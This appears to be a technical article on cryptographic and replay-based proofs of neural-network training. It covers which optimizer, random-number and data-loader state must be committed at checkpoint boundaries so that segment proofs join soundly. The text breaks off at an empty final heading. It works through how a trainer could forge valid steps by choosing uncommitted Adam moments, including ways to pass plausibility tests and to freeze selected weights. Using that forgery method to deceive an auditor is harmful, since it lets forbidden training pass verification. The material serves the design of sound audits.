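# Committing optimizer state, data order and schedules so that proofs of resumed training join soundly

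## What a proof about one training segment claims

A proof of training is evidence that a machine-learning model was produced by running a declared training procedure on declared data. The prover trains the model and produces the evidence. A verifier, who did not watch the training and may not trust the prover, checks it. The verifier might be a client who paid an outside firm to adapt a model, or a regulator who wants to know whether a developer used forbidden data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) wrote *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* with regulators and rival states in mind. Liu and Sharma (2026) wrote *Training Witnesses* for readers of research papers, who must now either believe a reported training run or pay to repeat it.

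Provers and auditors usually handle a long training run in segments, each a series of consecutive steps covered by one proof or one audit. A boundary is the point where one segment ends and the next begins. A verifier who has accepted every segment wants to conclude that the segments form a single run from the declared start to the released model. Whether that follows depends on what each proof claims about the two ends of its segment.

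### Training as a repeated step

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. At each step, the training program takes a batch, a small group of examples, and computes the gradient, which measures how the error on that batch would change if each weight changed slightly. An optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights. The optimizers commonly used for large models also use information stored from earlier steps. Adam and its variant AdamW keep two running averages for every weight, called the optimizer moments, one of past gradients (m) and one of past squared gradients (v). The next change to the weight depends on both moments and on the learning rate, which scales every update. The learning rate usually follows a schedule over the run, so the program must track the current step.

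All of this fits in one line:

S(i+1) = F(S(i), x(i))

Here x(i) is the batch at step i, and S(i) is the training state, which is everything the step depends on apart from its batch and the fixed program. The step function F is the declared computation that turns a state and a batch into the next state. A run of n steps applies F n times. In *ReplayAudit*, a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) include in the state the trainable weights, both moments, the step counters, the scheduler's position, the random-number generator's state and the data cursor, which marks how far training has got through the ordered examples. Liu and Sharma write the same equation but split the state into weights and optimizer state.

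People use the word "checkpoint" for two kinds of file saved during training. One holds the complete state, so F can continue from it as if training had never stopped. The other holds only the weights, which are enough to use the model but don't determine the next training step. The training record that Choi and colleagues propose contains weights-only checkpoints because, they say, developers routinely save them anyway. In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gives 18 segments. Xia and colleagues call a model-only snapshot "insufficient" because leaving out the moments, the schedule position, the random state or the data cursor can change how training continues, even when the weights look plausible.

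### Commitments, Merkle trees and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same value. A trainer who publishes the hash of a checkpoint has committed to it, because any other file handed over later would give a different hash. If the file has only a few possible contents, an outsider could hash every guess and find the right one. To prevent this, Xia and colleagues append a salt of 256 random bits to the file before hashing, and the trainer opens the commitment by disclosing both the file and the salt. Committing took 0.079 milliseconds per step on a model of 7 billion weights, where the step itself took about 3.5 seconds. A commitment only fixes the content of a file, so a trainer can still commit to invented numbers.

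A Merkle tree lets a prover commit to a long list and later prove what one entry is without supplying the rest. The prover hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that an example stands at a given place in a dataset of about a million, the prover supplies the example and the 20 neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. The verifier recomputes the root and checks that it matches the committed one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) hash each example together with its source, its licence and a digest of its preprocessing, so the verifier can check all of these with one path.

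A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form. The parties encode the statement as a circuit C of arithmetic operations that takes a public input p and a private witness w, and the prover claims that some w satisfies C(p, w) = 0. The prover runs a computationally intensive algorithm to produce a proof. The verifier runs a much faster algorithm on p and the proof, and never sees w. Soundness means that a verifier accepts a false claim only with a stated small probability. For training, p might contain commitments to the dataset and the weights, while w contains the data and weights themselves along with every intermediate value.

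"There exists" means that the prover may choose any part of w that the circuit does not tie to p. A system's name also does not always show exactly what it proves. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has "proof of training" in its title, but its public input consists of an architecture, an objective, a set of evaluation sequences, a commitment to the released weights and a claimed number. An accepted proof shows that those weights score that number on that objective, however they were trained, whereas a segment claim is about the training itself.

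### Three ways to check a segment

The most demanding method is to prove every step cryptographically. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, generate a proof for each step and combine the proofs recursively, so that the latest one covers all the steps before it. That proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps it covers. Generating the proofs is much slower. For VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, and a batch of 16 examples, each step took 15 minutes to prove. At that pace, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about 188 days, and GPT-2 is twelve times larger than VGG-11. More recent systems handle only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For one of these, VeriLoRA, Xia and colleagues quote 122 to 249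 seconds per step, a figure from its own developers. Liu and Sharma judge per-step proofs usually too slow to be practical. Their advantage is that the verifier learns neither the data nor the weights.

A verifier with access to the training states and batches can instead replay every step by loading the starting state, running F on the recorded batches, and comparing the result with the recorded end state. This takes about as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues point out that a government working this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits combined. Ordinary training also does not produce exactly the same weights when repeated on the same data, so the verifier must either accept results that are close or require settings that make the arithmetic deterministic, as Xia and colleagues do.

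A variant that takes less work is to seal the records and replay a random sample of steps. The trainer commits to a record of each step during training, then seals the list so that no entry can change. The verifier draws the sample only after the list is sealed, because a trainer who knew the draw beforehand could do those steps honestly and invent the others. Sampling can miss bad steps. In a sealed run of 200 steps, a verifier who checks ten at random will find a single bad step 5% of the time, and will find at least one of ten bad steps 41% of the time, by the formula that Xia and colleagues use. VeriML, an earlier system that they describe, combines sampling with cryptographic proof by drawing random steps and having the prover prove those cryptographically.

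The computation needed for proving and replaying is one reason to split a run. Several machines can prove separate segments at the same time, and an auditor who wants to replay step 5,003 can start from a saved state shortly before it instead of from the beginning. Hardware failures will also sometimes crash a long run on many processors, and restarting from the last checkpoint creates an unplanned boundary. Other boundaries are contractual, as when one company trains a base model and a second fine-tunes it on data that the first never sees. Neither company could then prove the whole history, even with unlimited computing power.

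### The same claim with weights and with full state

Write the state as S = (W, R), where W stands for the weights and R for everything else in it. Take a segment that begins in state S(a) and ends in state S(b). The weights-only claim about it runs as follows:

> There exist states S(a), …, S(b) and batches x(a), …, x(b−1) from the committed dataset such that S(i+1) = F(S(i), x(i)) for every i from a to b−1, the weights in S(a) have the published hash h(a), and the weights in S(b) have the published hash h(b).

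The public values in the statement that Akgül and colleagues prove are hashes of the first and last weights, together with commitments to the dataset and the training rules. The moments appear only as "internal traces" that must exist, and the formal statement sets no starting value for them. The protocol does link the moments from one step to the next, so a prover cannot replace them partway through a single proof. For a fine-tune that begins with a fresh optimizer, a declared rule that the moments m and v start at zero would supply the missing starting value. No such rule is available for a segment that begins mid-run, because its correct starting moments depend on the preceding steps. The retraining test of Choi and colleagues, which replays training, similarly takes a weight checkpoint, a data sequence and the training settings, with no separate input for the segment's starting moments.

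A toy case shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model has one weight W, and its optimizer keeps one running average m. At each step the optimizer replaces m with half the old m plus half the gradient, then subtracts the new m from W. The gradient is 2 on every batch. A trainer runs one step and W goes from 10 to 9, so m is now 1. Another honest step would give m = 1.5 and W = 7.5. To reach W = 3 instead, the trainer makes a separate claim about a second segment that starts at W = 9, and chooses m = 10 as the starting average instead of 1. The step then gives m = 6 and W = 3, as F requires.

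Both weights-only claims are true. Some starting state leads from 10 to 9 in one step, and another leads from 9 to 3 in one step. The weight file containing 9 ends the first segment and starts the second. But no run goes from 10 to 9 to 3, because any run that has just gone from 10 to 9 holds m = 1, and the second claim needs m = 10. The trainer could choose a starting state for each claim separately, so the second segment did not have to start with the optimizer state that the first ended with. The arithmetic is more complicated with Adam, because the optimizer divides by the square root of v and a segment has many steps, but the trainer can still choose two numbers, m and v, for every weight in the model.

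The trick works even with the many proof systems that establish that the prover knows a suitable witness, not merely that one exists, because the trainer in the example knows both starting states. Checking each segment more carefully will not find the trick either, because a verifier who replays the second segment from the state the trainer supplies will find it correct. Choi and colleagues study a different attack, called glueing, in which a trainer reports checkpoints from two different runs as one sequence. The reported step across the join never took place as training, so it tends to show up as an abnormally large jump in the weights, and retraining that segment exposes it.

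The remedy is to publish a commitment to the whole state at each end, and to claim:

> There exist states S(a), …, S(b) and batches x(a), …, x(b−1) from the committed dataset such that S(i+1) = F(S(i), x(i)) for every i from a to b−1, the published commitment c(a) opens to S(a), and the published commitment c(b) opens to S(b).

Now the segment that ends at W = 9 must publish a commitment to the pair (9, 1), and the segment that starts there with m = 10 must publish a commitment to (9, 10). A verifier can see that the two commitments differ without opening either. Liu and Sharma build this comparison into every step. Each of their records contains fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update, and the "after" values of one record must equal the "before" values of the next. The verifier supplies the initial weights and optimizer state. In their soundness argument,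 Liu and Sharma list swapping the optimizer state between records as one of the ways to insert an invalid update.

Even a claim about the full state covers only its own segment. As Xia and colleagues note, later steps can be computed correctly from a corrupted state, so a valid segment is no evidence that its starting state was reached honestly. That evidence has to come from the previous segment, whose final state commitment must equal this segment's initial one. This check covers only the values included in S, so if F reads a value that S omits, the trainer can choose a new value for it at every boundary.

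## Listing everything the next step depends on

A trainer can commit only to values that someone has listed, and standard saving code tends to leave out some that the next step needs. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), the official guide for the training framework PyTorch, gives example code for a checkpoint for resuming training. The code saves the epoch number (an epoch is one pass through the dataset), the model, the optimizer and the latest loss, and users can add other items. It does not save the learning-rate schedule, the position within the epoch or the state of the random generators. A run that restarts from only the four saved items will usually continue without an error message.

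### Making the inventory

The designer starts with the code for one training step, including the code that fetches the batch, and works backwards from the new weights to trace the source of every value the calculation reads. Some values are constants in the program, such as Adam's decay rates. The batch comes from the committed data. Any value that an earlier step changed belongs to the training state. The designer also lists everything the step leaves in memory, because a value that has no effect for another thousand steps is easy to miss when reading the code for one.

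For each value on the list, the designer decides whether the record will store it or give a rule for recomputing it from the step number and public constants. Recomputing is better where possible because it leaves the trainer nothing to choose. Values that depend on past gradients cannot be recomputed without running the training again. A few values are zero or empty at certain moments, and a rule that puts boundaries only at those moments removes the need to store them.

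PyTorch's state_dict is a useful but incomplete list of a model's contents. As Inkawhich explains, it contains the learnable parameters and any "buffers" that the programmer has registered. A count kept in an ordinary Python variable is not saved. With the loading option strict=False, PyTorch ignores names that do not match, so a renamed layer silently keeps its fresh starting weights. The state_dict also refers to the live weights rather than copying them, so a trainer who takes it at step 1,000 and hashes it three steps later commits to the weights of step 1,003.

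### Weights, moments and counters

Large models usually train in mixed precision, where most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit copies of the weights and the optimizer updates a 32-bit master copy. The master copy preserves small updates that would be lost to rounding in 16 bits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. After thirty such updates, the master copy holds 1.003 while the 16-bit copy still holds 1. A restart that rebuilds the master copy from the 16-bit one loses those updates. The record therefore has to store the master copy. A resumed run can round it to recompute the 16-bit copy, as long as the program specifies the rounding rule.

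The optimizer moments depend on every earlier gradient, so the record must store them too. Adam also needs a step counter t. Its moments m and v are running averages that start at zero and are too small early in training, so Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, where β₁ and β₂ are the decay rates, often 0.9 and 0.999. The moments and the counter have to match. If a restart at step 10,000 keeps the counter but sets the moments to zero, a gradient g gives m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g², with almost no correction. Adam then moves the weight by 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, times the learning rate. If the restart instead keeps the moments and resets the counter, the correction multiplies m by 10 and v by 1,000, and the next update is about a third of its proper size. These mismatches can happen by accident, but a trainer free to choose the moments can deliberately steer the update, as in the toy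 example above.

PyTorch's Adam keeps a separate step counter for each weight tensor, so a tensor that received no gradient on some steps will have a lower count than the others. A tensor that has never received a gradient has no moments. Red Hat's bug report *distributed checkpoint errors with unused weights and stateful optimizer* describes how PyTorch's distributed checkpoint code then stops with an error, even with its lenient loading options on. The boundary record needs a rule for missing entries, because otherwise two honest implementations may fill them in differently.

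For a model with 7 billion weights, the large items come to:

| Item | Bytes per weight | Size | How a resumed run gets it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB | Round the master copy |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 28 GB | Read from storage |
| Both Adam moments, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB | Read from storage |
| Partly accumulated gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB | Start at zero, if every boundary follows an update |
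| Running average of weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB | Read from storage, if the run keeps one |

The weights in both precisions and the moments total 98 GB. The resumed run can recompute the 16-bit copy, and leaving that out reduces the total to 84 GB, six times the 14 GB file that a developer might release. Inkawhich gives a lower ratio, "often 2~3 times larger than the model alone", which fits a model kept in 32 bits. In that case, 28 GB of weights and 56 GB of moments total three times the size of the weights alone. With an optimizer that keeps a single running average, the total would be twice the size of the weights. Everything else in the inventory is small by comparison, so its size is no reason to leave it out.

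### Loss scaling and other values that change outside the gradient

The smallest positive number in float16, another 16-bit format, is about 0.00000006, and smaller gradients can turn into zero. To counter this, PyTorch offers gradient scaling, also called loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. If the factor is too large, some gradients overflow. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.cuda.amp.grad_scaler* shows that the scaler then skips the optimizer's update and lowers the factor for the next iteration. It raises the factor again after many consecutive steps without an overflow, so it must also count those steps.

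The loss scaler's factor and count can't be derived from the step number, because both depend on which steps overflowed. A restart with the default factor can skip updates that the uninterrupted run would have applied. m43 (2024), in *Fix bug in resuming-from-checkpoint not working with mixed precision training*, reported that checkpoints in a Facebook Research code base lacked the scaler's state, and that the loss and accuracy curves were disrupted when training resumed at step 300. With the scaler's state in the checkpoint, the curves continued from where they had stopped. Skipped updates also make "step number" ambiguous. After three skips, the thousandth batch produces update 997, so the record has to include both numbers. Training in bfloat16 usually doesn't use a loss scaler. Some 8-bit methods set their scales from a history of recent maximum values, which also belongs in the state.

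Gradient accumulation creates temporary state. In their main workload, Xia and colleagues process each batch of 32 examples as four groups of eight, add up the gradients and update the weights once. If training stops after the second group, the partial sum is part of the state. A restart that loses the sum but keeps the data cursor computes the next update from 16 examples instead of 32. The simplest solution is to allow boundaries only right after an update and to declare that the sum starts at zero.

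Many developers keep a running average of the weights and release that average instead of the last weights. An ordinary training step never reads the average, so losing it does not affect how training continues, but it does change the released model. Nobody can rebuild the average without the earlier weights. If a claim is about the released model, its designer should therefore include the average in the state and its update in the step function. Some methods also use the averaged model as a teacher for the one in training, in which case the next step does read the average.

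Batch normalization layers, common in image networks, raise a similar problem. During training, they rescale their inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch, and they update running averages for use after training. PyTorch saves those averages as registered buffers. If a restart loses them, the next weights are usually unaffected, but the finished model can give wrong outputs. The resumed program must also be in training mode, which Inkawhich reminds users to set with model.train(). In evaluation mode, the layers would use the running averages instead of the current batch's mean and variance. Most large language models use normalization layers without running averages, so they have none to list.

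A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. In some of these models, the router adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing. After each training step, the program raises the bias of experts that received too few tokens and lowers it for those that received too many. The biases have no gradient, so a designer who lists only what the optimizer updates will miss them. Resetting them to zero sends tokens to different experts on the next step. The record must store the biases because they depend on how many tokens each expert received in earlier steps. A model with 60 layers of 256 experts has only about 15,000 of them.

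### Random generators on many processors

Training uses random numbers for shuffling and for dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's internal values at each step. Each random number comes from a generator, whose state changes with every draw. A single process may use Python's generator, a numerical library's, the framework's CPU generator and one on each GPU. If a restart loses the GPU generator's state, dropout switches off different values and the gradient changes. The record can store every generator's state, which takes a few kilobytes per device. Alternatively, the program can avoid saving generator state by deriving a new seed at every step from the run's seed, the step number, the device and the purpose of the random numbers.

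The rule for different devices needs care, as Hugging Face found when training SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 384 GPUs. The model did not fit on one GPU, so the team used tensor parallelism to split its weight matrices between two. Each GPU should have drawn its share of the starting weights from a different seed, but the code used the same seed on both, so the two shares were correlated. *The Smol Training Playbook* (Hugging Face, 2025) reports that the loss curve looked fine, but evaluations at around 1 trillion tokens showed the model doing worse than the team's earlier 1.7-billion-weight model had done at the same point.

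To find the cause, the team trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with and without tensor parallelism. The split version consistently had a higher loss, and by comparing the weights, the team traced the problem to the seeds. The fix adds each GPU's tensor-parallel number to the seed. The team then restarted the run, discarding the trillion tokens of training. Because the fault was in the starting weights, resuming correctly would not remove it, so the inventory should include the seed rule for each device.

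Other uses of randomness need other rules. In data parallelism, each GPU has a complete copy of the model and trains on different examples. The GPUs can start with different seeds and still have the same starting weights, because PyTorch copies the first GPU's weights to all the others, as a reply in the forum thread *Setting seed in torch DDP* explains. For shuffling, AWS's *The SageMaker Distributed Model Parallelism Library Configuration Tips and Pitfalls* tells users to choose the seed by data-parallel group, so that all GPUs holding parts of one model copy see the same data order. Under tensor parallelism, two GPUs may therefore need different seeds for the starting weights but the same seed for the data, which a single "seed" field cannot describe.

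Saving a generator's state is also useless unless the resuming program loads it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists a proposed change to Nanotron, Hugging Face's training framework, titled "Load random states from checkpoint". It also lists reports titled "Nanoset reuses same shuffling for repeated data (epochs)" and "Learning rate restart broken". These titles are weak evidence because they do not establish the cause or the effect on any particular run, but all three concern values in this inventory. A tutorial for another library, PyTorch-Ignite, restores the model, the optimizer and the "trainer", an object that tracks progress. The trainer's printed state shows 938 iterations, 2 epochs and an empty seed.

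### The position in the data

If a declared rule fixes every batch in advance, the data cursor can be computed from the number of batches processed and their sizes, so the record needs the rule and its constants but no separate cursor. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) teaches this design in its slides on pretraining, where the same seed, data files and mixing weights give the same batch on every processor in every run.

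Loaders that stream data have more state to save. To shuffle without holding the whole dataset in memory, such a loader might keep a buffer of 10,000 examples, return one at random and replace it with the next example from the file. A restart that resumes at the same place in the file with an empty buffer loses up to 10,000 examples and changes the order of the rest. The record can list the buffered examples by their positions in the dataset, which takes far less space than storing their text.

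Language-model training often packs documents, joining them end to end and cutting them into sequences of equal length. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, a document of 5,000 tokens fills one sequence and leaves 904 tokens for the next. A restart that drops those 904 tokens shifts the start of every later sequence, so the record must include the document and the offset within it. Loaders also usually fetch batches ahead of time, so the file reader may be several batches past the last one the model used. Restarting from the reader's position would skip those batches.

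A saved position in the data is meaningful only with the code that interprets it. Early in the SmolLM3 run, Hugging Face replaced the data loader because the old one was slowing training, and the loss became noisier on the same data. The new loader read consecutive sequences from each document, so one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch. To address this, the team shuffled the sequences beforehand, with a different seed for each epoch. Sequence number 5,000,000 would have referred to different text before and after that change. The loader's code and the prepared files therefore need to be as fixed as the step function.

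### Testing by stopping and resuming

A tester can check the inventory by training the same model twice, once with an interruption. Run A goes from step 0 to step 5,000 without a break. Run B stops at step 1,000, where the tester saves the listed state and ends every process. New processes load the saved state and continue to step 5,000. If the list is complete and the arithmetic is deterministic, the two runs match bit for bit at every step. If the old processes kept running, a value missing from the saved state could carry over in memory, and the test would not detect the omission.

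Even with a complete list, ordinary GPU code can fail this test because some operations add numbers in an order that varies between runs, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. The tester should therefore do Run A twice before interrupting anything, and turn on deterministic settings if the results differ. Xia and colleagues found that deterministic GPU routines made each step take 13% to 77% longer, depending on the model and sequence length.

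If the runs diverge, the first difference narrows the search. If the loss already differs at step 1,001, the tester should check the weights, the batch, the dropout generator and any router biases, which are all used to compute the loss. If that loss matches but the updated weights differ, the likely causes are the moments, the counters, the learning rate and the loss scale.

It also matters when the tester interrupts training. A shuffle buffer may be empty at the end of an epoch, so losing it then has no effect. Losing the loss scaler's count has no effect until the scale factor next grows, which by PyTorch's default takes 2,000 steps without an overflow. The tester should stop training in the middle of an epoch, once the moments and biases are well away from their starting values, then resume and continue past the next epoch and the next change in the scale factor.

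Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps from saved checkpoints, on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched bit for bit. This is good evidence that their list of state is complete for LoRA fine-tuning on matching hardware and software. But the replay on the 14-billion-weight model covered only 300 steps, in 60 intervals of five steps, so it could have missed a missing value that takes hundreds of steps to have an effect. Their checks also rejected copies of an honest run in which they had altered the first moments or the data position. A tester can do something similar by deleting one field at a time from the saved file. If the runs still match without a field, either the step does not need it or the test has not exercised it.

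The test misses any mistake that both runs share, because the runs will still match. The SmolLM3 seed fault would have passed, since both runs would have started from the same badly chosen weights. The test also misses any input that both runs read from the same place outside the record, such as a learning rate in a settings file that someone could edit at the next boundary.

### Exporting the step as a closed program

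A closed program receives everything it uses as an input and returns everything it changes as an output, as the step function F must. Training frameworks can produce one by running the code on sample inputs and recording the operations. Inkawhich shows how to export and save a PyTorch model this way, using a small model that adds 10 to its input. To list everything the next step depends on, the exported function has to cover the whole training step, including the gradients, the optimizer's update and changes to values such as router biases. Liu and Sharma rely on such stateless exports to replay steps without side effects.

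If the training code reads the learning rate from a global variable, the export may copy the variable's current value, say 0.0003, into the program as a constant. To detect this, the tester exports the training step at iterations 1,000 and 5,000 and compares the two programs. If the second has 0.0002 where the first has 0.0003, the learning rate is an input missing from the list. Constants that stay the same can remain in the program, because a commitment to the program fixes them. Random operations need a separate check, because an exported PyTorch program may still draw from the device's own random number generator when it runs.

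The tester then runs the exported program in a new process, supplies only the recorded state and the batch, and compares the result with the original run. The data loader needs the same check, but exporters built for array arithmetic generally cannot capture code that opens files and shuffles lists. The tester can instead run the loader in an isolated process that can access only the committed dataset, the loader's fixed code and its recorded state, and check that it produces the same next batches.

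## Committing the optimizer's moments

The step function runs on any moments it receives, so if a segment's claim fixes only the starting weights, the prover can choose the moments m and v. With AdamW, that is enough to turn any set of weights into almost any other in one valid step.

### The AdamW update

For each weight, step t of AdamW computes:

m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m̂ = m′ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

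v̂ = v′ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

W′ = W − η( m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λW )

W is the weight before the step and W′ the weight after it, g is the gradient for this weight, and η is the learning rate. The moments m and v come from the previous step, and m′ and v′ go to the next one. The start-up correction divides m′ by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v′ by 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t. With the usual decay rates, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, it hardly matters after several thousand steps. A small constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. The weight decay λ shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

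The ratio of m̂ to √v̂ determines how far the weight moves. It is close to 1 or −1 when recent gradients agree and close to 0 when they cancel out. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) puts its typical size at about 0.22 for β₁ = 0.9, so a weight usually moves by about a fifth of the learning rate.

### Choosing a moment that reaches any target

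The published hash fixes the starting weights, and these determine the gradient on a given batch. Suppose the trainer wants the step to end at a target T. Setting W′ = T and solving for the starting m gives:

m = [ (1 − β₁ᵗ)(√v̂ + ε)((1 − ηλ)W − T)/η − (1 − β₁)g ] / β₁

The trainer knows every quantity on the right-hand side. The gradient does not depend on the moments, so the trainer can solve each weight's equation separately.

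Suppose a trainer wants to move a weight from 0.20 to 0.50 in one step, with a learning rate of 0.001, a gradient of 0.01 and v = 0.0001. The decay rates are the common ones, there is no weight decay, and the step is late enough in training that the bias corrections are close to 1. Then v′ is also 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01. The weight has to rise by 0.30, or 300 learning rates, so m′ must be −300 × 0.01 = −3. The new gradient adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to m′, so 0.9m must be −3.001. The trainer therefore starts with m = −3.001/0.9, or about −3.33.

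A verifier who replays this step will get 0.50, and a zero-knowledge proof of the step will be valid. Doing the same for every weight takes one gradient computation and a little arithmetic. A trainer could secretly train a model on forbidden data, then prove a single step to it from any honest checkpoint. A proof that leaves the starting moments free therefore does not constrain the final weights, apart from small rounding limits.

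Ordinary range checks don't rule out an m of −3.33. Proof systems that store numbers as scaled integers check that each value fits in its allotted bits, but Akgül and colleagues recommend 12 to 16 bits for the whole-number part, and −3.33 needs only two bits there plus a sign. A stricter limit on m alone also fails, because the trainer can choose v too. With v = 0, an m of only about −0.107 produces the same jump from 0.20 to 0.50.

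In a longer segment, the false moment keeps affecting the weight after the first step. It contributes 0.9m to the first update, 0.81m to the second and so on, for a total of 9m. If v stays steady, an m of about −0.33 is enough to move the weight by 0.30 over a few dozen steps. Reaching an exact target is harder because later gradients depend on how the weights have changed, so the trainer would have to search for suitable moments. A trainer who can choose where segments end can avoid the search by making one segment a single step long.

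### Testing whether the moments are plausible

A verifier might try to reject moments that no honest run could have produced. Both moments are averages over the same gradients, so their sizes are related. Write g₀ for the latest gradient, g₁ for the one before it, and so on. If both averages began at zero, then:

m = (1 − β₁)(g₀ + β₁g₁ + β₁²g₂ + …)

v = (1 − β₂)(g₀² + β₂g₁² + β₂²g₂² + …)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products aₖbₖ is at most √(sum of aₖ²) × √(sum of bₖ²). Split each term β₁ᵏgₖ in the first line into aₖ = (β₁/√β₂)ᵏ and bₖ = (√β₂)ᵏgₖ. The squares of the aₖ form a geometric series that adds up to at most 1/(1 − β₁²/β₂), and the squares of the bₖ add up to v/(1 − β₂). This gives:

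|m| ≤ √v × (1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

For decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the factor multiplying √v is 0.1/√(0.001 × 0.189), or about 7.3. An honest run would approach this limit only if the gradient kept the same sign and grew by about 11% per step for dozens of steps.

The test rejects the m of −3.33 above, which is 333 times √v. But a trainer can still start every weight's m at the limit. The first step then moves each weight by about 6.5 learning rates, 30 times the typical amount, and the total movement from this starting m is 9 × 7.3, or about 65 learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.0003, that is 0.02, the standard deviation of GPT-2's initial weights. In a run of 18 segments, a trainer could add about 1,100 learning rates of movement across the 17 internal boundaries if the rate stayed constant, although the training in between would undo some of it.

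Honest training can also move a weight that far, but if the gradients were pure noise, a weight would drift by about √n learning rates in n steps, so drifting by 65 learning rates would take about 4,300 steps. A cheating trainer can move it that far in a few dozen steps and choose the direction for each weight, so the pushes can add up to a deliberate change in the model.

The limit on m also does not restrict v. Suppose gradients are around 0.01 and the trainer sets m = 0 and v = 1. These values pass the test, but the weight moves a hundred times too slowly. The false v shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so after 4,600 steps the updates are still ten times too small. A trainer could use this to freeze the weights that produce some hidden behaviour while training the rest of the model as declared.

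A stricter test could compare the moments of the whole model with those of typical honest runs. A trainer could still pass any test based on size by flipping the signs of chosen entries of m and keeping their honest sizes. Each flip shifts a typical weight by about four times the learning rate. To rule this out, the verifier needs the correct value of each moment, which depends on the training history.

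### The same problem with SGD and momentum

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum keeps one running value per weight. In the form used by Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, the update is:

m′ = μm + g

W′ = W − ηm′

The false starting value is m = ((W − T)/η − g)/μ, where μ is the momentum coefficient, often 0.9. With the same weight, target and gradient as before and a learning rate of 0.1, m is (−3 − 0.01)/0.9, or about −3.34.

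Without a v to compare m with, a plausibility test needs a limit on the gradients themselves. Many programs clip gradients, scaling down any whose length across all weights exceeds a limit G. A correctly computed m then has a length of at most G/(1 − μ), or 10G when μ = 0.9. Starting from a false m of that length moves the weights by a total distance of up to 9 × 10G × η, where η is the learning rate. With G = 1 and η = 0.1, the distance is 9, enough to move each of a million weights by 0.009.

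### Carrying the moments across

The most direct sound choice is to include the previous segment's final m and v in the state commitment at the boundary and start the next segment from exactly those values. The prover then has nothing to choose, and the boundary has no effect on training.

Mitra tested resumed training for computers that lose power on a schedule, such as those on satellites. He fine-tuned a GPT-2-style model with AdamW, using five random seeds. Restoring the full state after each interruption gave the same perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) as uninterrupted training, 24.863. The update rule implies this result, since a pause changes none of the rule's inputs if the program restores them all.

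The main difficulty is the size of the moments. The 7-billion-weight model above has 56 GB of them, and a zero-knowledge proof has to connect all 14 billion values to a commitment at each end of a segment. A verifier who replays the steps can use an ordinary hash, and Liu and Sharma use a fast one for the optimizer state. Carrying moments across also requires whoever holds them to share them. A company that releases a base model may want to keep them private, partly because m is an average of recent gradients and can reveal something about the last batches.

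### Declaring a reset to zero

The other main choice is a public rule that m and v start at zero. A proof circuit can then use the zeros as constants, so the starting moments are no longer part of the witness. A verifier that replays training can create the zero state without receiving a file. If the trainer salts the state commitment, either the proof must still show that the m and v part opens to zeros, or the trainer must open that part.

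The trainer has to declare the resets before training. Otherwise it could try each boundary both with and without a reset and keep the result it prefers. With 17 boundaries, that would allow up to 131,072 runs. In *zkDL*, a system for proving neural-network training (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the prover and verifier agree in advance on the number of steps, the optimizer and the learning rates. That agreement could also list the resets.

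A reset should also return the counter t to its starting value. On the next step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so almost every weight moves by the full learning rate, four or five times the typical amount. Developers therefore usually follow a reset with a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually from zero or close to it.

Developers already reset the optimizer between stages of large runs. Reflection, an AI company, trained a model with 501 billion weights and followed the main pretraining with two further stages, of 850 billion and 100 billion tokens. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the team reset the optimizer at the start of both further stages and warmed up the learning rate so that the moments could adapt to the new data. *KletterMix* (2026) continued training OLMo 3, a released model with 7 billion weights. Every run in its experiments loaded only the weights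 and started the optimizer, schedule, counter and random generators afresh.

Sometimes a training stage starts from weights that have no matching moments. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), with 375 billion weights, began its second stage from the average of four checkpoints saved 1,500 steps apart. No training step produced those averaged weights, so no saved m and v belong to them. The boundary rule could set the moments to zero, average those of the four checkpoints, or take them from one named checkpoint. The averaging of the weights also needs its own proof, because the proofs of training steps don't cover it.

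### What resets cost in training quality

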